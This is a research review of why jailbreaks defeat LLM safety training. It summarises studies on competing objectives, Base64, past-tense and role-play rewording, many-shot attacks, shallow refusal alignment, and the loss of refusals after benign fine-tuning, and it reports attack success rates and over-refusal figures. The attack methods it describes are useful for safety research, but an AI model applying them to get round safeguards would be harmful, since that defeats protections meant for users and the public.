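Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave a prominent explanation of why rewording gets past a refusal. In *Jailbroken*, they proposed two ways safety training can fail. Under competing objectives, a prompt sets the model's tendency to follow instructions against its tendency to refuse, and the model follows the instructions. Under mismatched generalisation, the model can process a kind of input that its safety training never covered, so it answers as if it had no such training. Researchers still sort attacks under these two headings, as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) does. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for these failures as insufficiently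 understood.

### Conflicting aims

Pretraining penalises a model for implausible continuations, instruction training penalises it for refusing harmless instructions, and safety training penalises it for helping with harmful ones. An attacker can write a prompt for which a refusal would score badly on the first two objectives. One attack that Wei and colleagues tested tells the model to begin its reply with a specific cheerful phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then a very unlikely continuation. Another attack tells the model not to use the wording that refusals normally contain.

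If this explanation is right, added instructions should work only when they conflict with refusing. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The model complied with one request when nothing was added, seven with the dictated opening, and two when that opening was a neutral greeting instead. It complied with eight when the prompt forbade the wording of refusals, and with none when those rules were reversed. The second comparison is more convincing because the difference is eight requests rather than five.

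These figures are out of date, but they show a limit of the hypothesis. On Claude v1.3, the dictated opening never worked, while the ban on refusal wording worked on five requests. Both models had learned to follow instructions and to refuse, and the hypothesis doesn't predict which tendency will be stronger in which model. Nor can it alone explain why one model resists requests about biology much longer than other harmful requests, since the tendency to follow instructions is presumably much the same for both kinds of request.

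Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not resolve the conflict because it is part of the training objective. RLHF penalises a model for drifting from its starting version, which would have answered many harmful requests. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, changed this part of the objective. For harmful prompts, they added a reminder about ethical standards to the start of the prompt given to DPO's frozen copy of the starting model, so that staying close to the copy meant staying close to a safer answer. Across a set of attacks and plain requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the average success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0%, and the model's score on a helpfulness test fell from 6.8 to 6.6. Staying close to the earlier model therefore seems to contribute to the problem, though most of the successful attacks still worked after the change.

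### Unfamiliar inputs

If the mismatched generalisation explanation is right, a weak model should fail to answer an encoded request because it cannot decode it. A stronger model should answer the request, unless its safety training included that encoding, in which case it should refuse.

The 2023 results partly fit this pattern. Wei and colleagues put requests into Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, and asked for replies in the same form. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3% of the requests and gave an unclear reply to 91%, mostly because it could not read them. GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude v1.3 with 38%. The order was reversed for a popular role-play prompt, which worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% to GPT-4 and none to Claude. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless question put in the same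 prompt. Claude was still vulnerable to other attacks, and all 32 requests succeeded under at least one of 28 attacks.

When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request in Base64, and not the reply, GPT-4 complied with three of 32 requests and Claude with none. The unfamiliar input was evidently not enough on its own, and asking for an unusual output format is also an instruction that can compete with refusal. The most successful single attack combined methods from both hypotheses and worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude. Wei and colleagues could not inspect either model's training data, and describe their evidence as indirect.

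Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, came closer to a direct test by changing the training. They had a model reword 100 harmful requests in the past tense. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests. It complied with 57% of the reworded ones on a single try and 88% at least once in 20 tries. The last figure was 65% when a second judge scored the responses. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the fine-tuning data and ordinary conversations made up the rest, the share of requests that succeeded within 20 tries fell from 74% to zero.

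This is good evidence for the coverage account, because the added examples closed the gap on requests not in the training data. However, over-refusal on harmless borderline requests rose from 3% to 22%, so some of the improvement may have come from the model becoming more cautious in general. When refusals made up only 2% of the data, over-refusal was 6%, but 24% of the harmful requests still succeeded.

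Gaps in coverage can also explain why one model can be more vulnerable than another to one attack but less vulnerable to a second. By one judge's scoring, past-tense requests succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against the newer GPT-4o. Optimised strings, an older and better-known attack, succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% against GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that newer models can be patched against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. The filters in front of OpenAI's o1 models had a similar gap, blocking 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

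More recent evidence is mixed. Phone-operating agents in *MobileJailBench* (2026) refused less often in 19 of 20 conditions when the harm was implicit in the task, which suggests that refusal training transfers poorly from conversation to action. Rare languages have long been a standard example of mismatched generalisation, but they now look like much weaker evidence. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that attacks in such languages on three open models had a success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching but 2.7% under a stricter judge. Keyword matching had counted replies without the usual words of refusal as successes, even when they gave the attacker nothing.

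It is also hard to say in advance which inputs will be unfamiliar. The past tense is common in English text, and refusal training that fails on it often carries over to other languages. Unless researchers measure coverage separately from attack success, they can call any disguise unfamiliar once it has worked. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also suggest that their result may arise because models treat questions about history as more benign than questions about the future. Summaries of o1's reasoning sometimes included an acknowledgement that a request might be harmful, followed by a decision to answer because it was historical. That looks more like a mistaken judgement than a failure to notice the danger.

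*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) measures coverage by comparing activations. During training, an algorithm disturbed the activations of Llama 3 8B to imitate jailbreaks, and the researchers tracked how far these disturbances overlapped with the activations that real families of attack produce. Robustness improved as the overlap grew. Training against disturbances that produced only a compliant opening covered few families, and its coverage levelled off early. Overlap and robustness changed over the same training steps, so their correlation doesn't show that greater coverage caused the improvement.

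### Trick questions as a test of coverage

If safety training fails because a disguise changes the surface of a request, training a model to ignore misleading surface details might help, even when the training material has little to do with safety. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72,000 trick questions derived from a Chinese online forum. One asks whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model that responds only to the short distance recommends walking, even though the car needs to be at the car wash.

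They trained three open reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A frozen copy of each model received a hint about the trap in each question, and the copy in training learned to match its predictions without seeing the hint. Some versions then went through safety fine-tuning on 2,500 openly harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, with no jailbreaks among them. On WildJailbreak, one of three benchmarks, the judge rated these shares of replies unsafe or controversial:

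| Model | As released | Trick questions only | Safety only | Trick questions, then safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83% | 72% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 64% | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 47% | 65% | 41% |

Plain safety fine-tuning did not lower the DeepSeek model's rate on this benchmark, although it did on the other two. Putting trick questions first lowered the rate in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 12 percentage points compared with safety fine-tuning alone. It also raised over-refusal by 0.8 to 2 points. When Wang and colleagues added trick questions to a stronger safety method, the average reduction was only 2.35 points, and the rate rose in two of the nine combinations.

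Their theory treats a request as having a meaning and a surface, and assumes that the model's internal representation is a linear function of the two. A disguise changes the surface by an amount $\rho$ and leaves the meaning alone. Let $\theta$ be the angle between this change and the surface changes that the trick questions covered. The average shift $D$ in the representation then satisfies

$$D \le \rho\,(e\cos\theta + L\sin\theta),$$

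where $e$ is small if the model has learned the trick questions well and they vary enough, and $L$ is its sensitivity to surface changes that training did not cover. Suppose $\rho = 1$, $e = 0.1$ and $L = 1$. A disguise that lies wholly within the covered changes ($\theta = 0°$) can shift the representation by at most 0.1. At 30° the limit is already 0.59, and at 90° it is 1. A fairly small uncovered part can thus undo most of the guarantee. The theorem doesn't imply that an uncovered disguise will work, only that this training offers no protection against it.

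This makes the coverage account more precise, but the experiments don't test the formula because Wang and colleagues didn't measure the overlap. They also ran each training configuration only once and didn't separate the effect of the questions from that of the training method. About 1% of the questions concerned safety, and the team didn't repeat the training without those questions.

After safety fine-tuning, the written reasoning of the versions with and without trick questions identified the real request in a disguised prompt at similar rates, within two percentage points of each other. But the versions with trick questions were 14 to 16 points more likely to let a safety rule decide the answer before any harmful planning began. In one example, the model with ordinary safety fine-tuning identified the risk but still followed the misleading instruction, which fits competing objectives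 better than mismatched generalisation. Better coverage and a stronger drive to refuse could both have produced the overall gain.

### Making a behaviour rare without removing it

Long-context attacks, which use invented examples of compliance, test whether safety fine-tuning removes a behaviour or only inhibits it. In 2024, Anthropic reported that fine-tuning raised the amount of context such an attack needed but did not change the pattern by which it strengthened with more examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the underlying pattern, a power law, on Llama 3.1 8B. If fine-tuning had removed the behaviour, adding examples should eventually have stopped helping the attacker, but each further example continued to help.

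*Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* (2024) describes similar behaviour in a toy model, a small transformer fine-tuned to predict points on curves without going above a set ceiling. When its context was filled with examples that exceeded the ceiling, the model began to exceed it too, and did so more often as the context grew. Fine-tuning had taught the model to stay under the ceiling but had not removed its ability to compute higher values.

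Nguyen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They found that repeated sampling can produce unsafe replies after an initial refusal. Like the evidence from long contexts, their results concern behaviour and can't show what fine-tuning did to the weights.

### Arguments that no training can prevent jailbreaks

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the idea that unwanted behaviour survives training into a theorem. It has three premises:

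1. The model's distribution over text is a mixture of a badly behaved component, with some weight $\alpha$ above zero, and a well-behaved one.
2. The two components remain distinguishable. Each further sentence drawn from the bad component raises the logarithm of the odds in its favour by more than some fixed amount $\beta$ on average.
3. The bad component behaves badly whatever the prompt.

The proof works like updating a belief on evidence. For a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad component against the good one become

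$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)},$$

where $P_-(s)$ and $P_+(s)$ are the probabilities that the bad and good components give to the prompt. Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence adds exactly $\beta = 5$, multiplying the odds by about 148. After two sentences the bad component has a weight of about 2%, after three 77%, and after four 99.8%. To bring average behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the bad component's level, a prompt of

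$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough. If training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only about 1.4 more sentences. Choosing the best-behaved of 100 replies adds less than one.

Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B Chat, using a version fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for the bad component. From their measurements, they predicted that the model would stop behaving well after about three sentences, which was close to what they observed. But they tested personality and opinion, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, rather than requests for dangerous help. No one can extract the actual bad component from a model, so the premises can't be checked directly.

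The first premise assumes little by itself, since one can split any distribution into two components. The claim that one component stays bad under every prompt and always remains distinguishable from the rest is doubtful. A model could learn to treat a long run of bad text as a warning sign, so text that should strengthen the bad component would instead trigger a refusal. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, whereas serious misuse needs accurate help over many exchanges.

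Su and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and a query, the wording that asks about it. They first assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, so rewording changes only their probabilities. They also assume that harmful answers remain possible after safety fine-tuning, citing experiments that obtained such answers to plain requests just by changing how replies were sampled. Finally, they assume that an attacker can find wordings that move the model's output probabilities by up to a distance $\epsilon$ towards harmful answers. They count a jailbreak as successful if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a small threshold $p$. At $p = 0.01$, for example, the attacker would need about 100 tries to get a harmful answer.

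From these premises, Su and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that a jailbreak exists:

$$1 - \gamma_s\,(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a_\epsilon$ grows with the attacker's reach and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. They expect that ratio to be high, because the harmful answers in pretraining data are far more varied than the safe ones people can write. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly training concentrates models' outputs in the region that the attacker can't reach. If $\Phi(a_\epsilon) = 0.99$ and $\gamma_s = 1$, the bound is 99%. If $\gamma_s = 200$, the bound is $-1$, which gives no information. So the theorem rules out complete protection only when training hasn't concentrated outputs strongly enough in that region, and safety training is meant to produce that concentration.

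It is just as uncertain how far an attacker can shift a model's output by rewording a request. Su and colleagues assume the extent of this shift, which robustness tests are meant to measure. Their premise that only the concept matters also fits poorly with dual-use requests, where the wording may change what a reasonable answer contains. They acknowledge that context affects what is harmful and that their framework may not fully cover multi-turn conversations.

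Both arguments leave out the safeguards that deployed products place around the model. In the extension by Wolf and colleagues, a selector must always show the best of 100 replies, even if all of them are bad, whereas a classifier can block all 100. Limits on prompt length and bans on accounts that repeatedly attempt attacks can also stop an attack that is possible in principle, and Wolf and colleagues accept that length limits could serve as a safeguard.

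Even if every premise held, the theorems would not explain why jailbreaks succeed unevenly, because they would apply equally to the model that AISI broke in 10 minutes and the one that took over seven hours. The quantities $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may well differ between models and kinds of harm, but Wolf and colleagues derive only upper limits on the prompt length an attack needs. A much shorter attack may exist, so a model with a higher limit could still be easier to jailbreak.

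## What safety fine-tuning changes in the weights

Behavioural evidence suggests that safety fine-tuning inhibits harmful answers without removing the model's ability to give them. Comparing the model's weights before and after fine-tuning can show how it does this. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, using a small transformer that they trained on an artificial language so that they could control exactly what made a request unsafe.

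### An artificial language with unsafe requests

Whether a request is harmful depends on the combination of task and object. Designing a bomb is harmful, but designing a cycle or giving the history of bombs is not. Jain and colleagues built their language to reflect this. Each input contains task tokens, which stand for operations such as "design", and text tokens, which stand for objects such as "cycle" or "bomb". Each task token specifies a rule for replacing each symbol in the text with another, so there is always one correct output. A random grammar generates the text, and whether an input counts as unsafe depends on which tasks are paired with which branch of the grammar.

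The model first learned the language, then how to follow instructions in it. Safety fine-tuning taught it to answer unsafe combinations with a single "null" token, equivalent to a stock refusal, and to keep carrying out the safe ones. Jain and colleagues compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning raised the probability of the null token. Unlearning did the same and also lowered the probability of the reply the model was meant to avoid. DPO used the same two replies as a preference pair.

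The language also included jailbreaks modelled on the two failures that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Competing-objectives jailbreaks combined a safe task with an unsafe one, or used text that belonged partly to a safe branch of the grammar and partly to an unsafe one. Mismatched-generalisation jailbreaks used task tokens that never appeared in safety fine-tuning but performed the same operations as tokens that did, much as a familiar request can be written in a rare language.

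### A signal the old weights could not produce

All three methods changed the weights only slightly. Jain and colleagues focused on the first feed-forward matrix in the last two layers, which safety fine-tuning changes from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$. They found that $\Delta W$ sends unsafe inputs into a null space associated with $W$.

The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it turns into zero. For example,

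$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns any input $(a, b)$ into $(a + b,\ 0)$. The input $(1, -1)$ becomes $(0, 0)$, so it lies in the null space. There are also outputs that this matrix can never produce, because the second number is always zero. The missing direction, $(0, 1)$, is the null space of the transposed matrix, which has the rows and columns of $W$ swapped. The finding concerns this second null space.

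Suppose a safe request reaches the matrix as $(2, 0)$ and an unsafe one as $(1, 1)$, where the second number measures danger. $W$ turns both into $(2, 0)$, so nothing after it can tell them apart by its output. Now let safety fine-tuning add

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The safe request still comes out as $(2, 0)$, but the unsafe one comes out as $(2, 1)$. The rest of the network can use the new second number as a signal to refuse. If a jailbreak disguises the unsafe request so that it arrives as $(1.9, 0.1)$, the output is $(2, 0.1)$. This is nearly the same as the output for the safe request, so the model carries out the task.

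Jain and colleagues found that the outputs of $\Delta W$ lay largely in directions that $W$ could barely produce, far more so than when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions. Unsafe inputs triggered $\Delta W$ strongly, while safe inputs hardly triggered it. The activations therefore formed two clusters, one for safe and one for unsafe inputs, which were most distinct in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more than supervised fine-tuning did.

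To check whether $\Delta W$ was responsible, the researchers replaced $W$ with $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$ and varied $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 separated the clusters. Values above 1 made the supervised version more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs. In the example above, $\alpha = 3$ would raise the disguised request's signal from 0.1 to 0.3 and leave the safe request's output unchanged.

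Successful jailbreaks in the artificial language barely triggered $\Delta W$. Against one model fine-tuned with DPO, inputs with mixed text succeeded 97.2% of the time and inputs with mixed tasks 31.5%. The more successful attack also produced activations closer to those of safe inputs. This could explain why some disguises work better than others, since an attack would succeed to the extent that it removes what the safety weights respond to. But Jain and colleagues analysed only the attempts that succeeded, so they didn't show that, within one kind of attack, successful attempts resemble safe inputs more than failed ones do.

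Experiments on real models confirmed part of this. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B showed the same two clusters when tested on 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English. The researchers also extended the weight comparison to Llama models, comparing each chat model with its pretrained version. Chat training teaches much more than refusal, so safety training may account for only some of the difference. The jailbreak measurements above come from the small model. Real jailbreaks may not all work by making a request look safe, since OpenAI's o1 sometimes flagged a past-tense request as possibly harmful and answered it anyway.

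### Bypassing toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, published earlier in 2024, Lee, Bai and colleagues reached a related conclusion about toxic language. They studied GPT-2 medium, an old model with about 355 million parameters that only continues text, and found 128 vectors in its feed-forward blocks that push the output towards abuse. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and its average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

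DPO hardly changed the weights. Every group of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before training (1 would mean an identical direction), and the toxic vectors stayed where they were. Tiny changes across many weights in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, which now mostly avoided the region that activates those vectors. Making a few of the toxic vectors easier to activate brought toxicity back to its original level, which is good evidence that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text rather than removed it. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy kept the changes small and widely spread.

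*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, 2024) later corrected part of this explanation by testing how much of the improvement came from lower activations in toxic neurons. The researchers set the 256 most toxic neurons in each pre-DPO model to their average post-DPO activations and measured toxicity again. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

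The rest came from small shifts throughout the feed-forward blocks. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved the activations away from toxicity and the others moved them towards it, leaving a net reduction. Changing all the neurons in the first group reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. This is partly expected, because Yang and colleagues put neurons in this group if their contribution to toxicity fell. But their results rule out the idea that DPO works mainly by turning down a few neurons that promote toxicity. The toxic vectors also survive the training.

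### How few weights refusal depends on

Other experiments found that refusal depends on a small part of the model. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wei and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Jailbroken*). Removing 3% of a model's parameters, chosen for their role in safety, undid its safety training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reviews later studies with similar findings. One attributed over 90% of the causal effect on safety to about 5% of neurons, another traced refusal in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and a third bypassed refusal through a single neuron.

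These results are compatible with the widely spread changes that Yang and colleagues found. Removing a component tests whether refusal needs it, whereas copying in its activations tests whether it is enough to produce the effect. The effects of a change spread over the whole network might also have to pass through a few neurons to reach the reply. The behaviours differ too, since a model can learn to continue text politely without learning to refuse anything.

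Someone with only chat access can't remove neurons, so results from removing them apply less directly to ordinary jailbreaks. If refusal depends on a few components, a disguised request only has to avoid activating those components.

### Whether the training method explains vulnerability

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem also trained three open base models in three ways. With SFT, the models learned to imitate safe replies. With reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT), they learned to imitate replies that first reasoned about whether the request was harmful. With ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model, they learned from preferred and rejected replies. The table gives the share of prompts whose reply the classifier Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe, for 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 from StrongREJECT. The last column gives over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts.

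| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ra-SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Ra-SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
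| Gemma 2 9B, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, Ra-SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest unsafe rate on both tests for every model, although its lead over Ra-SFT was negligible for Qwen3 on StrongREJECT. Reasoning helped a great deal on StrongREJECT but very little on WildJailbreak. The model also mattered, since Llama was about six times as vulnerable to WildJailbreak as Gemma after ORPO.

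The comparison isn't completely fair, because ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other two methods used 20,000. ORPO may also have made the models less capable. On four-option multiple-choice exam questions, Llama scored 35.5% after SFT and 28.5% after ORPO, while guessing would give 25%. Some of ORPO's low unsafe rate could therefore come from the models being unable to produce unsafe answers rather than from suppressing them.

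The fine-tuning method changed how the models computed refusal. In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after Ra-SFT. Nguyen and colleagues connect these differences to particular weaknesses. In Llama after SFT, a single attention head had the largest effect on refusal, and it worked against refusing. They think that attention heads respond strongly to wording, which would leave such a model vulnerable to role-play and similar framings. In Qwen3, feed-forward blocks had the largest effect after every method, and the model resisted those framings better but remained vulnerable to encodings.

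Gemma doesn't fit this explanation. By the researchers' measurements, both SFT and ORPO left refusal spread fairly evenly over its components, yet 31.0% of StrongREJECT prompts succeeded after SFT and none after ORPO. The researchers' ranking of the components was also unstable in these two versions. Resampling the prompts gave rank correlations of only 0.45 and 0.39, where 1 would mean the same order each time.

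*Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents* (Reddy, 2025) describes a clearer gap between models trained by other developers. Reddy's team searched for optimised strings that would work on any request. They soon found a string with a 60% success rate on Vicuna, which had gone through SFT only. Strings were hard to find for Llama 2 7B and Starling 7B, which had also gone through preference training. The strings they did find worked poorly, and none transferred between models. But Reddy can't tell whether the difference came from preference training or from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model so that its developers can train it to resist those attacks. He also found Llama 3 easier to break than Llama 2.

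The starting model can matter as much as the method. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) applied DPO with the same published safety preferences to three models of about 7 billion parameters. A judge rated 0.06% of Mistral's replies to openly harmful requests as harmful, compared with 7.6% of Vicuna's and 66.3% of Alpaca's. In the Olmo 3 checkpoints that Latif and colleagues tested, DPO slightly raised the unsafe rate.

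Preference training, such as DPO, often produces refusals that are harder to break than those produced by imitation (SFT), but we can predict little from the method alone without knowing the starting model and the training data. The choice of method also can't explain why AISI needed 30 times as long to get help with biological harms as with other harms from the same model, unless the developer trained it differently for different harms.

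### Why a little further training can undo refusals

Companies often train models further after safety fine-tuning to adapt them to their own work, and this can remove refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers reported that further training on even a single prompt could remove refusals from open models.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions with helpful replies. The share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand lowered Llama's starting rate to zero, but the same 100 examples then raised it to 85.7% when the extra training had used 256 safety examples, and to 59.6% when it had used 10,000.

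Refusals collapse after training on ordinary examples even when those examples don't conflict with safety, though conflict seems to make the loss worse. Researchers had often blamed the loss on a few examples whose updates happen to conflict with safety, so Guo and colleagues ranked ordinary examples by how strongly they did so and trained on the 100 that conflicted least. With one ranking method, the unsafe rate still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With another, the least conflicting examples did more damage than random ones in one of three comparisons.

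They decoded Llama's residual stream after each layer as if that layer were the last. After the further training, the logits of words that begin a refusal still rose through the later layers, but those of words that begin an answer rose earlier and ended up higher. So the model still produced a signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to answer outweighed it.

This explains why so little data can be enough. Every new example shows the model answering, so training raises the probability of answering in general. In the earlier example with two possible opening tokens, the apology had a logit of 4 and the answer a logit of 2, so the model had an 88% chance of refusing. If further training raises the answer's logit to 5, the chance of refusing falls to 27%, even though the apology's logit is still 4.

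Guo and colleagues trace the failure to the final layer, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one, refusal's lead over compliance recovered by 96.9%. But that activation goes almost straight to the output, so copying it nearly amounts to copying the answer. Their other main measurement is sharpness, defined as the largest eigenvalue of

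$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log probability of refusing harmful request $i$. Its square root gives the typical change in that log probability for a small step, per unit of step size, in the most sensitive direction. Sharpness rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last feed-forward block, so the same small step would change the log probability about 3.3 times as much. For a similar measure on science questions, the rise was only 1.2-fold. However, this gradient is small when the model is nearly certain to refuse and tends to grow as refusal becomes less likely. The increase may be a result of losing refusals rather than the cause.

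Ten safety examples were enough to bring the unsafe rate back to zero after training on the 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Such a quick recovery suggests that the model could still recognise harmful requests, but a few examples could also teach it to refuse more requests in general. The researchers' tests of knowledge and reading comprehension would probably not detect that.

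The damage from 100 examples depends on the training method. The 75.4% came from updating all of Llama's weights, which also cut its score on a general-knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training harmed more than refusal. With LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, the unsafe rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples. It reached 44.8% after 5,000, so limiting the updates delayed the loss of refusals but didn't prevent it.

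*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such protection might wear off, because the curvature of the new task's loss can bend later updates towards the weights that matter for safety even if the first updates avoid them. Under its assumptions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. The experiments by Guo and colleagues don't test this law, because full fine-tuning had already eliminated most refusals with the smallest dataset they tried.

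### Which refusals last

The wording of refusals may also affect how long a model keeps refusing. Zhang and colleagues found that about half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with the same few words, while the most common opening for harmless requests appeared in only about 1% of replies. They suspected that a model learns a stock refusal as a string of words with little connection to the meaning of the request.

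To test this, they trained Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests with one fixed refusal, one fixed but irrelevant sentence, or a safe reply written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps and also produced them for new harmful requests. Learning to refuse this way looked much like learning any other arbitrary sentence. The request-specific replies required much smaller changes, with a gradient about an eighth the size of the fixed refusal's. But these replies differed from the fixed refusal in both length and content, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

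Zhang and colleagues then gave three base models safety fine-tuning with either kind of refusal, followed by 10,000 harmless examples. They measured the share of replies to openly harmful requests that a judge rated harmful:

| Model | Stock refusals: before | Stock refusals: after | Specific replies: before | Specific replies: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
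| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Models trained on specific replies always ended up safer than models trained on stock refusals, but they had also started safer. On Llama, their harmful rate rose by 26 percentage points, compared with 38 for models trained on stock refusals. On Mistral it rose slightly less than with stock refusals, and on Qwen it rose more. A parallel experiment with DPO also gave mixed results, and the rise was larger for the new method on two of three models.

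Zhang and colleagues also measured how probable each model's safe replies were under the original model. More probable replies tended to last better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67 within each model. Across all models together, the correlation fell to 0.28, so this probability accounts for only a small part of the overall difference. Even when the safe replies were written for each request, every model still gave harmful replies at least 45% of the time after the later harmless training, in both experiments.

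## Why refusal depends on the opening words of the reply

Like Llama 3, other chat models have stock ways of refusing. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the 330 harmful instructions in a benchmark called HEx-PHI, and Gemma 1.1 7B opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety depends largely on these few words, because safety fine-tuning mainly changes how a model begins its reply and leaves it much like the base model after that. The paper calls this shallow alignment.

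"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports an experiment in which base models continued replies that already began with the start of a refusal. Without that opening, a GPT-4 judge rated 68.6% of the Llama 2 7B base model's replies harmful, and 85.4% of Gemma 7B's. Starting the reply with "I apologize" cut both rates to about 14%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" cut them to 2.1% and 1.0%. A base model has already learned from pretraining text that people who decline a request rarely go on to fulfil it. So a developer could make a base model look safe just by making the opening of a refusal likely.

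### Measuring the depth of safety training

To find out whether real safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared safety-tuned models with their base versions one token at a time. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions. At each position $k$ of an answer, they computed the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

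$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

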